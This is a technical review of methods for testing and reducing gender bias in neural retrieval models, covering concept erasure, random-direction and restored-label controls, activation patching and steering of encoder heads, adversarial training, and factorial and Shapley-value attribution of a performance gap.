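| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Flips it, with linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
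| FGSM | Flips it, with a neural network | 0.89 | 0.40 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes each embedding to the other side of their boundaries instead of removing the directions.

A completeness of 0.33 means that the new probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. The formula measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. A probe that predicted "singular" with 83% confidence for every erased sentence would get the same score even if the embeddings contained no information about number, so the score is not the share of information that INLP removed.

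Canby and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this reading. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so no real embedding is an example of successful removal. A probe trained on real embeddings may therefore make unreliable predictions for erased ones. A flipped embedding is easier for the probe to classify because it should resemble the embedding of a real sentence about "boys".

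*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, raises a similar objection to erasing gender with LEACE. It calls erasure ill-defined for gender because the benchmark's texts switch between two genders and have no version without gender.

The objection is weaker for retrieval because many documents mention no gender. Researchers could embed the male, female and neutral versions of a text from Grep-BiasIR, erase gender from the first two embeddings, and check whether the results are close to the neutral embedding.

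Unfamiliar embeddings also cause less trouble when researchers edit the final embeddings of a bi-encoder, because no further layer processes them and the effect of a projection on a dot product can be calculated with a formula. Erasure at an earlier layer is riskier because the remaining layers must process unusual vectors. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) argues that an edit does more damage to other information when it moves an embedding outside the region where real embeddings lie, and introduces an eraser that keeps embeddings close to that region.

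### Gender that a linear eraser leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still recover nearly all gender information after linear erasure. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested this on GloVe word vectors in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. Most of their classifiers used kernels, which are similarity functions that let a classifier draw curved boundaries. Before erasure, every classifier identified a word's gender association with over 99% accuracy.

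| Classifier | Accuracy after linear erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear | 54% |
| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
| Polynomial kernel | 98% |
| Small neural network | 97% |

The researchers then built erasers aimed at particular kernels. An eraser aimed at a polynomial kernel reduced that kernel's accuracy to 59% on average, but a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%. The neural network reached 97% whichever eraser they used.

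Newer erasers do better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* presents a method that removed most gender information from the embeddings of several language models. The method's guarantee of complete removal assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the embedding. This assumption fails for biographies in which most nurses are women, though small violations did little harm in the paper's simulations.

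Using this method in retrieval would also require a control, because it replaces each embedding with the output of a new neural network, and the dot product of two such outputs may not measure relevance. Researchers would have to train the same network without the part that removes gender and check that its outputs still retrieve well.

Leftover gender information matters only if the system can use it. A bi-encoder's dot product can't separate texts about women from texts about men with a curved boundary. A result from Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that nonlinear erasure may add little to linear erasure in such cases. They used vector similarity to measure how much more strongly male names than female names were associated with scientific rather than artistic fields. The association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with both linear and nonlinear erasers. A cross-encoder, or a later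 layer of the same encoder, could still use nonlinear traces.

### Random directions and restored labels

Erasure can change a system's behaviour just by damaging the embeddings. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing, used two controls to check for this, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated them with three erasers. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's final layer and measured how well BERT then predicted words.

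For the random-projection control, researchers remove as many directions as the erasure did, but choose them at random. If this lowers accuracy as much as erasing the property, the drop may come from the number of directions removed rather than from what they encode. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the result for random directions after the slash. Accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure.

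| Property erased | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, but never more than mean projection or LEACE, which remove only one direction per class.

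For the same two properties, INLP used 779 and 765 projections. The standard BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing to predict words from. The failed control therefore shows only that INLP removed too much for the test to work, not that BERT ignores grammar. The outcome also varies between runs. In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, the property with 45 classes passed the control, with 12.3% accuracy after INLP and 56.5% after random projections.

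This problem should be smaller for gender. With two classes, each round of INLP removes one direction, so even 35 rounds leave most of an embedding intact.

In the restored-label control, researchers erase the property and then give the system the correct labels as an extra input. The labels should repair the loss if the system got worse because it lacked the property, but not if the erasure destroyed something else. With the labels restored, accuracy was about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP it was 87%, 92% and 97%, so for the first two properties, INLP had probably destroyed other useful information about the words.

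Most of these figures are higher than the original 94.1%, so the labels must help BERT more than the erased information did. This extra help could hide some damage.

A version for retrieval could add a separate gender term to the score after erasure:

new score = s(q, d) after erasure + c · z(q) · z(d)

Here z is 1 for a text about women, −1 for a text about men and 0 for a text that mentions no gender, and researchers choose the weight c using a separate set of queries. The term is zero for neutral queries. If adding the term restores the quality of results for queries like "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?", the loss came from missing gender information. The control queries in the MultiContrievers experiment ruled out general damage, but not damage to other information that only the gendered queries needed.

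### Information that is correlated with gender

Erasing random directions is a poor control for damage to information that is correlated with gender. A topic that is much more common in texts about women lies partly along the gender direction, so erasing that direction also removes some information about the topic, while erasing a few random directions leaves it mostly intact.

Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of texts about women and men. Seven of every eight texts about women are about nursing and the eighth is about engineering, and the proportions are reversed for texts about men. The first number of each text's embedding is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for nursing and −1 for engineering. A nursing query has the embedding (0, 1), so the ranker does not use gender.

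The average embedding is (1, 0.75) for women and (−1, −0.75) for men. The difference, δ = (2, 1.5), mixes gender with topic. Erasing gender changes the scores for the nursing query as follows.

| Text | Score before | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, women | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Nursing, men | 1 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| Engineering, women | −1 | −1.12 | −1.75 |
| Engineering, men | −1 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

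The ranker scored the two nursing texts equally before the erasure, and now ranks the one about men higher. Both methods make the average score of texts about women equal to the average for texts about men, which is 0 here. Since most of the texts about women are about nursing, the averages can be equal only if texts about women score lower than texts about men on the same topic, or if the ranker stops distinguishing the topics. Someone who saw only the changed ranking might conclude that the ranker had used gender before the erasure.

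*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes the same failure for classifiers that predict a person's profession. The paper proves that a gender probe can rely partly on profession even when the gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If profession helps to separate those examples, such a probe will use it because doing so widens the margin.

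They also tested INLP on classifiers that had no reason to use the erased property. One of these predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user. They trained it only on tweets by people of one gender, so gender could not help it make this prediction. INLP should have left this classifier unchanged, but its accuracy fell below 60% whenever gender was correlated with mentioning others in INLP's training data. An erasure test would therefore make the classifier appear to depend on gender.

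Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the property INLP was meant to erase. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues used INLP to try to erase sentence length. By the time accuracy began to drop, a change in length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

Canby and colleagues reply that methods that remove a property have the most serious faults, and that flipping the property is more reliable. Their figures support this for completeness but not for selectivity, where AlterRep, which flips the property, scored 0.72 and INLP, which removes it, scored 0.78. Flipping gender could also change a correlated topic.

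A better precaution is to learn the gender direction from texts in which every topic has as many women as men. In the nursing example, δ would then be (2, 0), and neither eraser would change the scores for the nursing query. This works only for topics that researchers know about and can label, so they should also try the eraser on a system that doesn't use gender, as Kumar and colleagues advise. The eraser should have no effect on that system.

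### Stereotypes and facts in the same components

Even an eraser that removes only gender information may remove more than the bias. A ranker needs this information to answer the query "female nurse", and it may use the same information to favour women for the query "nurse".

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) studied this overlap in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They compared factual prompts, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", with stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". The expected next word is "she" for both, based on fact in the first and stereotype in the second. For each kind of prompt, they looked for a small set of connected components that could reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Components found with stereotyped prompts often worked for factual prompts too, and vice versa.

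They then found the neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set their outputs to zero. The table gives the expected word's average probability as a percentage.

| Prompts | Before | 10 neurons switched off | 50 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 67.7 | 63.6 | 47.0 |
| Factual | 91.5 | 90.1 | 79.9 |

Turning off 50 neurons raised the probability of a neutral word on stereotyped prompts from 3% to 29%, but the model also lost factual knowledge. A benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would not measure that loss, so the erasure would look like a success.

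The overlap is partial, since stereotyped predictions fell by 21 points and factual ones by 12. These models also generate text rather than rank documents, and switching off neurons is different from projecting an embedding. But retrieval studies face the same risk if they test an eraser only on neutral queries.

One reason for such overlap is that a network may have to store many features in few numbers. If two features have directions with cosine ρ, removing one direction leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, so a cosine of 0.6 means a 36% loss. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) examined the extreme case in small networks that compressed 16 features into four numbers. They placed two features at opposite ends of one axis, so ρ was −1. Removing one of them more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other, from 0.020 to 0.046 with a direct projection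 and 0.044 with LEACE.

The researchers had imposed that arrangement. In networks that learned their own arrangement, the two features pointed in nearly opposite directions in 5% of runs, and in 48% when the researchers made the features occur together less often. Whether gender shares an axis with other features in a real retrieval encoder is an open question.

Engineers could keep the factual use of gender in a search engine by removing the gender direction only from queries that don't call for one gender, such as "nurse" but not "female nurse". This works because removing a direction from the query alone removes its effect on the dot product between query and document.

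### Equal averages but unequal rankings

Even after LEACE or mean projection equalizes the average scores of texts about women and men, the scores can vary more widely in one group than in the other.

Suppose that after erasure both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for group A and 1.2 for group B. About 2.3% of the scores in group A exceed 2, compared with 4.8% in group B. The imbalance grows towards the top of the list, as the expected numbers for 10,000 texts in each group show.

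| Score above | Texts from A | Texts from B | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 478 | 68% |
| 3 | 13 | 62 | 82% |
| 3.75 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 91% |

The last row describes roughly the top ten results. Nine of them come from group B, although the groups are the same size and have the same average.

In one version of their method, Avitan and colleagues follow LEACE with a step that removes the largest differences in covariance, which measures how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. A step like this could reduce the imbalance in the example but would not necessarily remove it, because distributions with the same mean and variance can still differ at the extremes.

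A skew that survives erasure may also come from the corpus rather than from gender information in the encoder. If the texts about men cover a wider range of topics, more of them may match a given query very well and more may match it very badly. Their scores would then have a larger spread, and a better eraser would not fix the skew. To check for this, researchers can compare the spread of scores among texts on the same topic. They should also report the gender mix of the top results, since average scores can look fair even when the top results are skewed.

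### Using gender and learning to use it

Two encoders could produce identical embeddings even if one learned to associate nursing with women from its pre-training text and the other learned it from relevance judgments. Erasing gender would change their rankings in the same way, so an erasure test can't show which source the association came from.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar warning that researchers who study only the final version of a model can misjudge where its features came from. They consider controlled changes to the training data the strongest evidence of the data's influence, but say that researchers rarely make such changes at realistic scale because of the cost.

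Erasure is cheaper than retraining, which is a good reason to use it first. If removing gender barely changes a ranker's skew, there is less reason to retrain the ranker to target gender associations. The two experiments could still give different results, because retraining can also make an encoder more precise about women.

### What positive and null results support

Suppose that erasing gender reduces a ranker's skew. This supports the claim that information along the erased directions contributed to the skew in the finished system. Three controls make it more likely that this information was gender:

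- Removing equally many random directions should have a much smaller effect.
- Erasing a direction learned from topic-balanced texts should still reduce the skew.
- The same eraser should not change the results of a system that doesn't use gender.

The researchers should also report how erasure changes the results for gendered queries. If results for "female nurse" get worse, the erased direction carried useful information as well as bias. The researchers can then restore gender labels to estimate how much of that loss came from removing gender information.

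If erasure changes nothing, that is evidence only that the behaviour did not need the removed information at that point in the system. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may have other copies of the information or other ways to produce the same behaviour. For example, a ranker that has lost the direction for "she" and "he" might still identify women by their first names.

Researchers who get a null result therefore need to train a new probe after the erasure, on the same kinds of queries and documents that the ranking test uses. The probe should be nonlinear if the system can use nonlinear information. They also need evidence that the erasure affected something it should have affected. The MultiContrievers experiment had such evidence, because results for gendered queries got worse while the performance gap stayed the same.

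Finally, the measure must be sensitive enough to detect a change. Researchers can test this by adding a known bias of a plausible size, for example by moving all neutral queries slightly towards the female side. If the measure does not detect that bias on the available queries, an unchanged score after erasure is not evidence that gender had no effect.

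## Changing gender inside the encoder

Erasure removes gender information from an embedding. Researchers can also replace that information. As the encoder processes a text, they insert activations from a copy of the text with the gender swapped, then check whether the score changes. These activations come from a real text, whereas an erased embedding may not resemble the embedding of any text.

### Patching one pair of texts

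A network like BERT keeps a running vector for each word of a text. The vector starts as the word's input embedding, which the network looks up before the first layer. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, which copy information from other words, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. To produce the text's embedding, the encoder either averages the words' final vectors or takes the final vector of a marker at the start of the text.

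Activation patching replaces one of these internal signals. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) adapted the method to retrieval, and Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, describe software for it. A patch takes three runs. With the two nursing texts and the invented scores from earlier, they are:

1. Encode the men's text, store all the internal signals and record the score, 5.5.
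2. Do the same with the women's text, which scores 6.5.
3. Encode the men's text again, but replace one signal, such as the output of one attention head at the word "men", with the stored signal from the women's text at the word "women". Let the remaining layers run and record the new score.

If the new score is 6.1, the replaced signal accounts for 0.6 of the one-point difference. Researchers repeat the third run for each component they want to test.

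The two texts have to line up word for word, so Chen and colleagues, who used this method to study gender in bi-encoders, edited some texts in Grep-BiasIR. For example, they changed "moms" to "mothers" because their encoders split "moms" into two pieces but kept "parents" whole. They also added "adult" before "hair loss" in the neutral phrase "9 triggers of hair loss", to match "male hair loss" and "female hair loss". Adding a word may itself slightly change the neutral version's score.

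With X_i for the version that scores lower and X_j for the one that scores higher, their formula for the patching effect is

PE = [ s(X_i after the patch) − s(X_i) ] / √( 1 + [ s(X_j) − s(X_i) ]² )

In the example, this is 0.6/√2 = 0.42. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing. Chen and colleagues say an effect of 1 means the patch accounts for the whole difference, but the formula gives less than 1 even in that case. A full recovery, which would raise the men's text to 6.5, would have an effect of 0.71. If the two texts had differed by only 0.1 points, a full recovery would have an effect of 0.10. The formula stops pairs with tiny differences from dominating the average, but the result is not a percentage of the difference.

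They always patched from the higher-scoring version into the lower-scoring one, regardless of which gender scored higher. The results can therefore show which components make two versions score differently, but not why one gender scores higher more often.

### Following a single path

A patched head can affect the score directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced for language models, separates these effects. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) describes the four runs the method needs. The first two are the same as before. In the third, researchers encode the men's text with one head's output taken from the women's text, hold the other components at their original values, and store the signal that reaches a chosen later component. In the fourth, they encode the men's text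 again, replace only that later component's signal with the stored one, and record the score.

Chen and colleagues let the feed-forward networks recompute their outputs instead of holding them fixed, so an effect they trace to an attention head may come partly from these networks.

### How five encoders score the three versions

Chen and colleagues tested five bi-encoders that compare embeddings by dot product. Three of them, including the widely used TAS-B, are based on DistilBERT, and the others on MiniLM and BERT. The researchers scored the male, female and neutral versions of each text against its query.

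Many texts scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, both gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version scored above the female one more often than not. The drops in score from female and male wording were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.89).

The preference for neutral versions isn't clearly a bias. None of the queries mentions gender, so a text about "women" or "men" is slightly more specific than the user asked for, and an encoder could score it lower for that reason. The high correlations fit this explanation, because a text whose score drops a lot with one gender's words usually drops a lot with the other's. A general penalty for being specific can't explain why male versions score higher than female ones, although unusual wording in some swapped texts may contribute to that gap.

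### The route from gender words to the score

Activation patching had an effect at the gender words and at the start-of-text marker. Patching the gender words had an effect even before the first layer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates in the input embeddings.

This was bound to happen. The two versions differ only in their gender words, so replacing the input embedding of every gender word in the men's text turns it into the women's text. The result confirms that the patch works, but it doesn't show that the input embedding of "women" is biased, because later layers could treat two equally good word vectors unequally.

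In the later layers of encoders that use the start marker, the effect of the gender words fell while the marker's effect rose, so attention heads probably moved the information from the words to the marker. In encoders that average all the word vectors, the effect stayed at the gender words, whose vectors enter the average directly.

Path patching then identified five heads in the last two layers of the DistilBERT encoders. The two with the strongest effects, heads 3 and 11, were in the last layer. The same heads mattered in all three comparisons between versions. In MiniLM, the effect was weaker and spread over more heads.

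In BERT, the main heads were also numbers 3 and 11 of the last layer, probably because DistilBERT is a compressed BERT whose layers start as copies of some of BERT's. Four of the five encoders are therefore based on BERT, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than agreement between five unrelated networks would be. It does suggest that these heads acquired their role in pre-training, because the encoders used the same heads despite different retrieval training.

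### Replacing a head's output with its average

To check that the heads matter, Chen and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over all the texts, so that the output is the same for every version. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) contrasts this with zero ablation, which also removes whatever the head contributes equally to every text. The table compares these interventions for an invented head that outputs a single number, averaging 0.2 over all texts.

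| Intervention | Output, men's text | Output, women's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 |
| Patch from the women's text into the men's | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Steering towards the women's text, at strength 1 | 1 | 3 |

Mean ablation reduced the score differences in all three comparisons, most of all between male and female versions. But it did not reduce the largest differences in the comparisons with neutral versions.

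In the texts where these differences persisted, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" The neutral text for this query contains "partner" and the gendered versions do not, so the neutral text matches the query better simply because it shares that word. When Chen and colleagues left such texts out, ablation had a more even effect on the rest. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) warn about this kind of result in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, noting that an explanation can fit well on average and still fail badly on some inputs, possibly because the network handles those inputs by a different mechanism.

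Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry word matching as well as gender, and that this is why ablation failed for these texts. The second claim is doubtful. If the heads carried most of the advantage that "partner" gives, ablating them should have removed it. The advantage survived, which suggests that much of the word match reaches the embedding by another route, such as the running vector of the word "partner" itself.

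There is separate evidence that the heads do both jobs. They attended more to words shared with the query when the text was relevant. Chen and colleagues compare them to the four "relevance scoring heads" that Lu and colleagues found in a cross-encoder. Those heads combine how well each query word matches the document with how rare the word is, and they respond almost identically whether researchers add "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto" to a text about Quebec.

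The comparison is limited because a bi-encoder encodes the document without seeing the query. Its heads can't match document words to query words. They can only pass on words that are likely to be important, and the matching happens later in the dot product. Earlier evidence also suggests that the mechanism is spread across more heads in a bi-encoder. When Parry and colleagues added query words to documents, several heads of a cross-encoder responded consistently, but no single head of a bi-encoder responded strongly.

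Ablation can also underestimate a component's effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), language models judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer, and many later components partly counteracted them. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to a score and a later component subtracts 30% of what the neuron adds. Removing the neuron lowers the score by only 0.7 points, because the subtraction disappears too. This should matter little for the retrieval heads in the last layer, since only one feed-forward network comes after them, but it could hide part of the effect of the heads one layer earlier.

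### Steering at two points

Steering adds a vector to the encoder's internal signals instead of replacing them. To build the vector, Chen and colleagues averaged the difference in signals between two gendered versions of the same texts. They multiplied it by a strength α between −5 and 5 and added it either to the input embeddings of the gender words or to the outputs of the important heads in the last layer. They tested the result on 100 texts from the dataset.

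Steering the heads shifted the preference as intended. One DistilBERT encoder favoured female versions at α = 5 and male ones at α = −5. Steering the input embeddings in either direction shrank the difference between male and female versions towards zero.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the second effect is true neutralisation or just noise. Simple geometry may explain the effect. Suppose "women" has the input embedding (1, 1) and "men" has (1, −1), where the second number carries gender and the first carries the rest of the meaning. The steering vector is (0, 2), so steering with α = 5 changes the embeddings to (1, 11) and (1, 9). BERT-style networks rescale their vectors after each step. If these vectors are scaled to length 1, the distance between the two words falls from 1.41 before steering to 0.02 after it. With α = −5, the distance is the same, but both vectors point the other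 way along the gender axis.

In this example, the first number also falls from 0.71 to about 0.1, so the rest of the word's meaning is nearly lost. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this explanation. If the random vector shrinks the differences just as much, the effect has little to do with gender.

The strongest settings are also far from normal operation. Steering at α = 1 moves a signal by about the distance between its values for the two versions, and steering at α = 5 moves it five times as far. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded in proportion to a change only while the signal stayed between those two values, and that the response levelled off beyond the opposite version's value.

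Steering the heads may be an easy way to adjust a trained encoder, but the experiment measured score differences, not the quality of search results. Because the heads also carry information about relevance, steering could make the results worse. The researchers say the feed-forward networks, which they did not study in detail, may also play a part.

### Why this agrees with the erasure test

Chen and colleagues found that gender words change scores through identifiable parts of the encoder. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues erased gender from their encoders' embeddings, but the bias remained. These results are compatible because the first study measured the swap difference and the second measured the performance gap.

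A swap difference is measured between two versions of one text for the same query, so any nonzero difference must have passed through the encoder, and patching only identifies the path it took through it. A performance gap can exist even if the encoder's output doesn't depend on gender, because the gap is measured across different questions.

One encoder can have both. Suppose an encoder adds 0.3 points to the score of every text about a man, and the texts about women in the corpus are less detailed. The table shows the scores without the added 0.3 points.

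| Query | Relevant passage | Strongest competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | 5.0 (about a man) | 4.6 (about a man) | Right answer first |
| About a woman | 4.5 (about a woman) | 4.7 (about a woman) | Wrong answer first |

The bonus raises the scores of both passages for the first query and of neither for the second, so it changes neither result. Removing it doesn't change the performance gap. But for the query "career opportunities nurse", the men's version of the nursing text scores 0.3 points higher than the women's version only when the bonus is present.

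Such a bonus would affect a performance gap if texts about men often competed with the right answers to questions about women. This competition is less likely when the encoder uses the gender word in the query to rank those texts lower.

The studies also used different encoders, since none of the five that Chen and colleagues tested was a Contriever. To check the explanation, researchers could score the Grep-BiasIR texts with the MultiContrievers before and after erasure. If the swap difference shrinks while the performance gap stays the same, both findings hold in a single encoder.

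### Adversarial training

Other researchers have trained rankers to ignore gender from the start. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, built AdvBert, a BERT cross-encoder with an added classifier. A cross-encoder produces one vector for the query and document together. From this vector, one part of AdvBert computes relevance, while the added classifier tries to tell whether the text is gendered or neutral. The training objective is

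min over ranker, max over classifier:  relevance loss − classifier loss

The classifier learns to detect gendered text, and the ranker learns to produce vectors that make the classifier fail. This worked only when the training data was balanced. About 79% of the original examples were neutral, and with that mix the classifier did not learn to recognise gendered text, so training the ranker against it was useless.

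In 2025, Seyedsalehi and colleagues tried a gentler design called disentanglement, which splits the vector into two parts, one trained to predict relevance and the other to predict gender. Only the relevance part is used to rank documents. The table shows both methods on the 215 neutral queries for which skewed results could reinforce inequality. Neutrality is the NFaiRR score, where higher means more neutral.

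| Ranker | Neutrality before | Neutrality after | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, two-layer BERT | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.188 | 0.149 |
| Adversarial, four-layer BERT | 0.854 | 0.931 | 0.216 | 0.160 |
| Disentangled, MiniLM | 0.811 | 0.866 | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| Disentangled, four-layer BERT | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.166 | 0.140 |

The AdvBert rows show the versions with the highest neutrality. Rekabsaz and colleagues saved 80 versions of the larger ranker, with different settings and amounts of training. When they chose among these by retrieval quality as well as neutrality, they reached a neutrality of 0.900 and an MRR of 0.215, with almost no loss of MRR. For the query "how important is a governor?", a passage that calls the governor "he" moved from second place under BERT to eighth under AdvBert.

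Seyedsalehi and colleagues got much worse results when they ran AdvBert themselves. Its MRR on these queries was 0.043 with the four-layer BERT and 0.009 with MiniLM, and AdvBert's developers confirmed these low values. Its skew was also close to zero. But randomly ordering 200 candidates, one of them relevant, would give an MRR@10 of about 0.015. A ranker that performs at this level barely ranks by relevance, so its low skew shouldn't count as a success.

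Disentanglement lowered the word-count ARaB for the top 10 results from 0.137 to 0.046 with MiniLM and from 0.106 to 0.013 with BERT. Retrieval improved only with MiniLM, although the paper claims that disentanglement improves it. MiniLM's MRR@10 rose from 0.394 to 0.409 for queries about men and from 0.318 to 0.351 for queries about women, which narrowed the gap from 7.6 to 5.8 points. With 1,405 queries per gender, chance could account for much of that change. If the change in reciprocal rank had a standard deviation of 0.25 across queries, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 0.9 points.

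This design does not force gender information out of the part that ranks documents, and some remained there. In a test, that part's association of men with science and women with the arts fell by only 24% with MiniLM and 17% with BERT.

The researchers then added an adversary to remove the remaining gender information. Skew rose from 0.046 to 0.124 with MiniLM and from 0.013 to 0.208 with BERT, and the latter figure is about twice the skew of the original BERT ranker. They suggest skew rose because some neutral queries need gendered answers. One of the 215 queries asks what "rsm" means in home care, and the relevant passage describes a medical programme for pregnant women and women with breast cancer, among others. The result contradicts the expectation that a ranker with less access to gender must return less skewed results.

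### What retraining shows about the original ranker

A fall in skew after retraining shows that the new training changed the ranker's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that gender information caused the original skew, because retraining can change every part of the network. AdvBert, for example, takes a trained BERT ranker and trains it further on the balanced data with the adversary. Comparing it with the original ranker therefore mixes the effects of the adversary, the extra training and the new data. Training the original ranker for just as long on the same data without the adversary would separate the adversary's effect from the other two.

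Retraining can also compensate for a skew that came from the corpus, as the training with gendered negatives may have done. In a small experiment before they built AdvBert, Rekabsaz and colleagues removed gender words from queries and documents, but the results became no fairer. This suggests that the skew did not depend much on the ranker's use of those words, yet adversarial training reduced it. However, they describe the experiment only briefly, without figures, and a ranker can still infer gender from names or topics.

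A change to a finished ranker is better evidence about that ranker. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built one that allows such changes. A Backpack network gives each word several fixed vectors, called senses, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them:

o_i = Σ m(ℓ) · a(ℓ, i, j) · C_ℓ(x_j),  summed over all words j and senses ℓ

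Here C_ℓ(x_j) is sense ℓ of word x_j, and the weights a depend on the context. The multiplier m(ℓ) is normally 1. To find the senses that carry gender, the researchers compared pairs such as "he" and "she" and looked for senses in which the two words point in opposite directions. They then set m to 0.5 for the two most gender-sensitive senses and left the rest of the trained ranker unchanged.

On the 1,765 non-gendered queries, the word-count RaB for the top 10 results fell from 0.064 to 0.053, below BM25's 0.062. MRR@10 on the standard MS MARCO test queries fell from 0.334 to 0.325. Since nothing else changed, the two senses must have contributed to this ranker's skew.

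Halving two randomly chosen senses, like the random-direction control for erasure, would help show whether the original two had their effect because they carry gender. The result also applies only to a Backpack ranker, and other encoders have no built-in senses to scale down.

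## Dividing one gap among several sources

A test that alters one source shows how much the performance gap changes when everything else stays the same. Adding up the results of several such tests can give a wrong total, because the effect of one change may depend on whether researchers have already made another. They have to test the changes in combination to divide the gap among its sources.

The gap is a function of four inputs:

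gap = G(queries, corpus, training data, embeddings)

Each of the four inputs can have an original and a changed version, such as matched queries, a corpus with equally detailed articles about women and men, balanced training data, and embeddings without gender. A factorial design measures the gap for all 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Only changing the training data requires a new ranker, so two trained rankers are enough for all 16 measurements, ignoring random variation between training runs.

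### A constructed example with two sources

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers vary the queries and the training data and keep everything else fixed. The table shows the gap, in points.

| | Original training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original queries | 10 | 7 |
| Matched queries | 6 | 5 |

If the researchers match the queries first, the gap falls by 4 points, and balancing the training data then removes 1 more. If they balance the training data first, the gap falls by 3 points, and matching the queries then removes 2 more. Depending on the order, queries therefore account for 4 or 2 points of the gap, and training data for 1 or 3.

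If the two changes had independent effects, the remaining gap would be 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 points. The actual gap is 5 points because the effects overlap by 2. This could happen if the original ranker fails on queries about women that share few words with their relevant passages. Matching drops some of these queries, and balanced training teaches the ranker to handle them, so both changes remove the same failures.

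Retrieval researchers already use factorial designs for other purposes. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 96 combinations of settings for a question-answering system and used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to divide the variation in scores among the settings and their interactions. Neither the prompt for rewriting queries nor the retrieval method had a significant effect alone (p = 0.13 and 0.18), but their interaction did (p = 0.03). Testing one setting at a time could not have found an interaction, although this one could be due to chance because at least a dozen effects were tested.

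No published study appears to have done this for a gender gap. Seyedsalehi and colleagues changed the training data but kept the same test queries, which corresponds to the top row of the table.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each source's effect over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the reduction in the gap after researchers change the set of sources S, and let n be the number of sources. Then

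share of source i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other sources, including the empty one. In the example, the share is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points for queries and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for training data. The remaining 5 points stay unexplained.

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, list four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

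- The shares add up to the total.
- A source that never changes anything gets zero.
- Two sources with the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- If researchers add two measures together, the shares add up too.

The rule is unique only if one accepts these conditions. It splits the overlap of 2 points equally, but the measurements don't show that half of it belongs to each source. Researchers could instead report 2 points that only matching removes, 1 that only balancing removes, and 2 that either change alone removes. That description is more informative because engineers can also see from it what they would gain by making both changes.

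Shares also depend on which sources the researchers list. Suppose balanced training removes 3 points of the gap solely by changing the gender information in the embeddings, and erasing that information removes the same 3 points. If the researchers list only training data, its share is 3 points. If they also list embeddings, each source gets 1.5 points, although the effect of balanced training has not changed.

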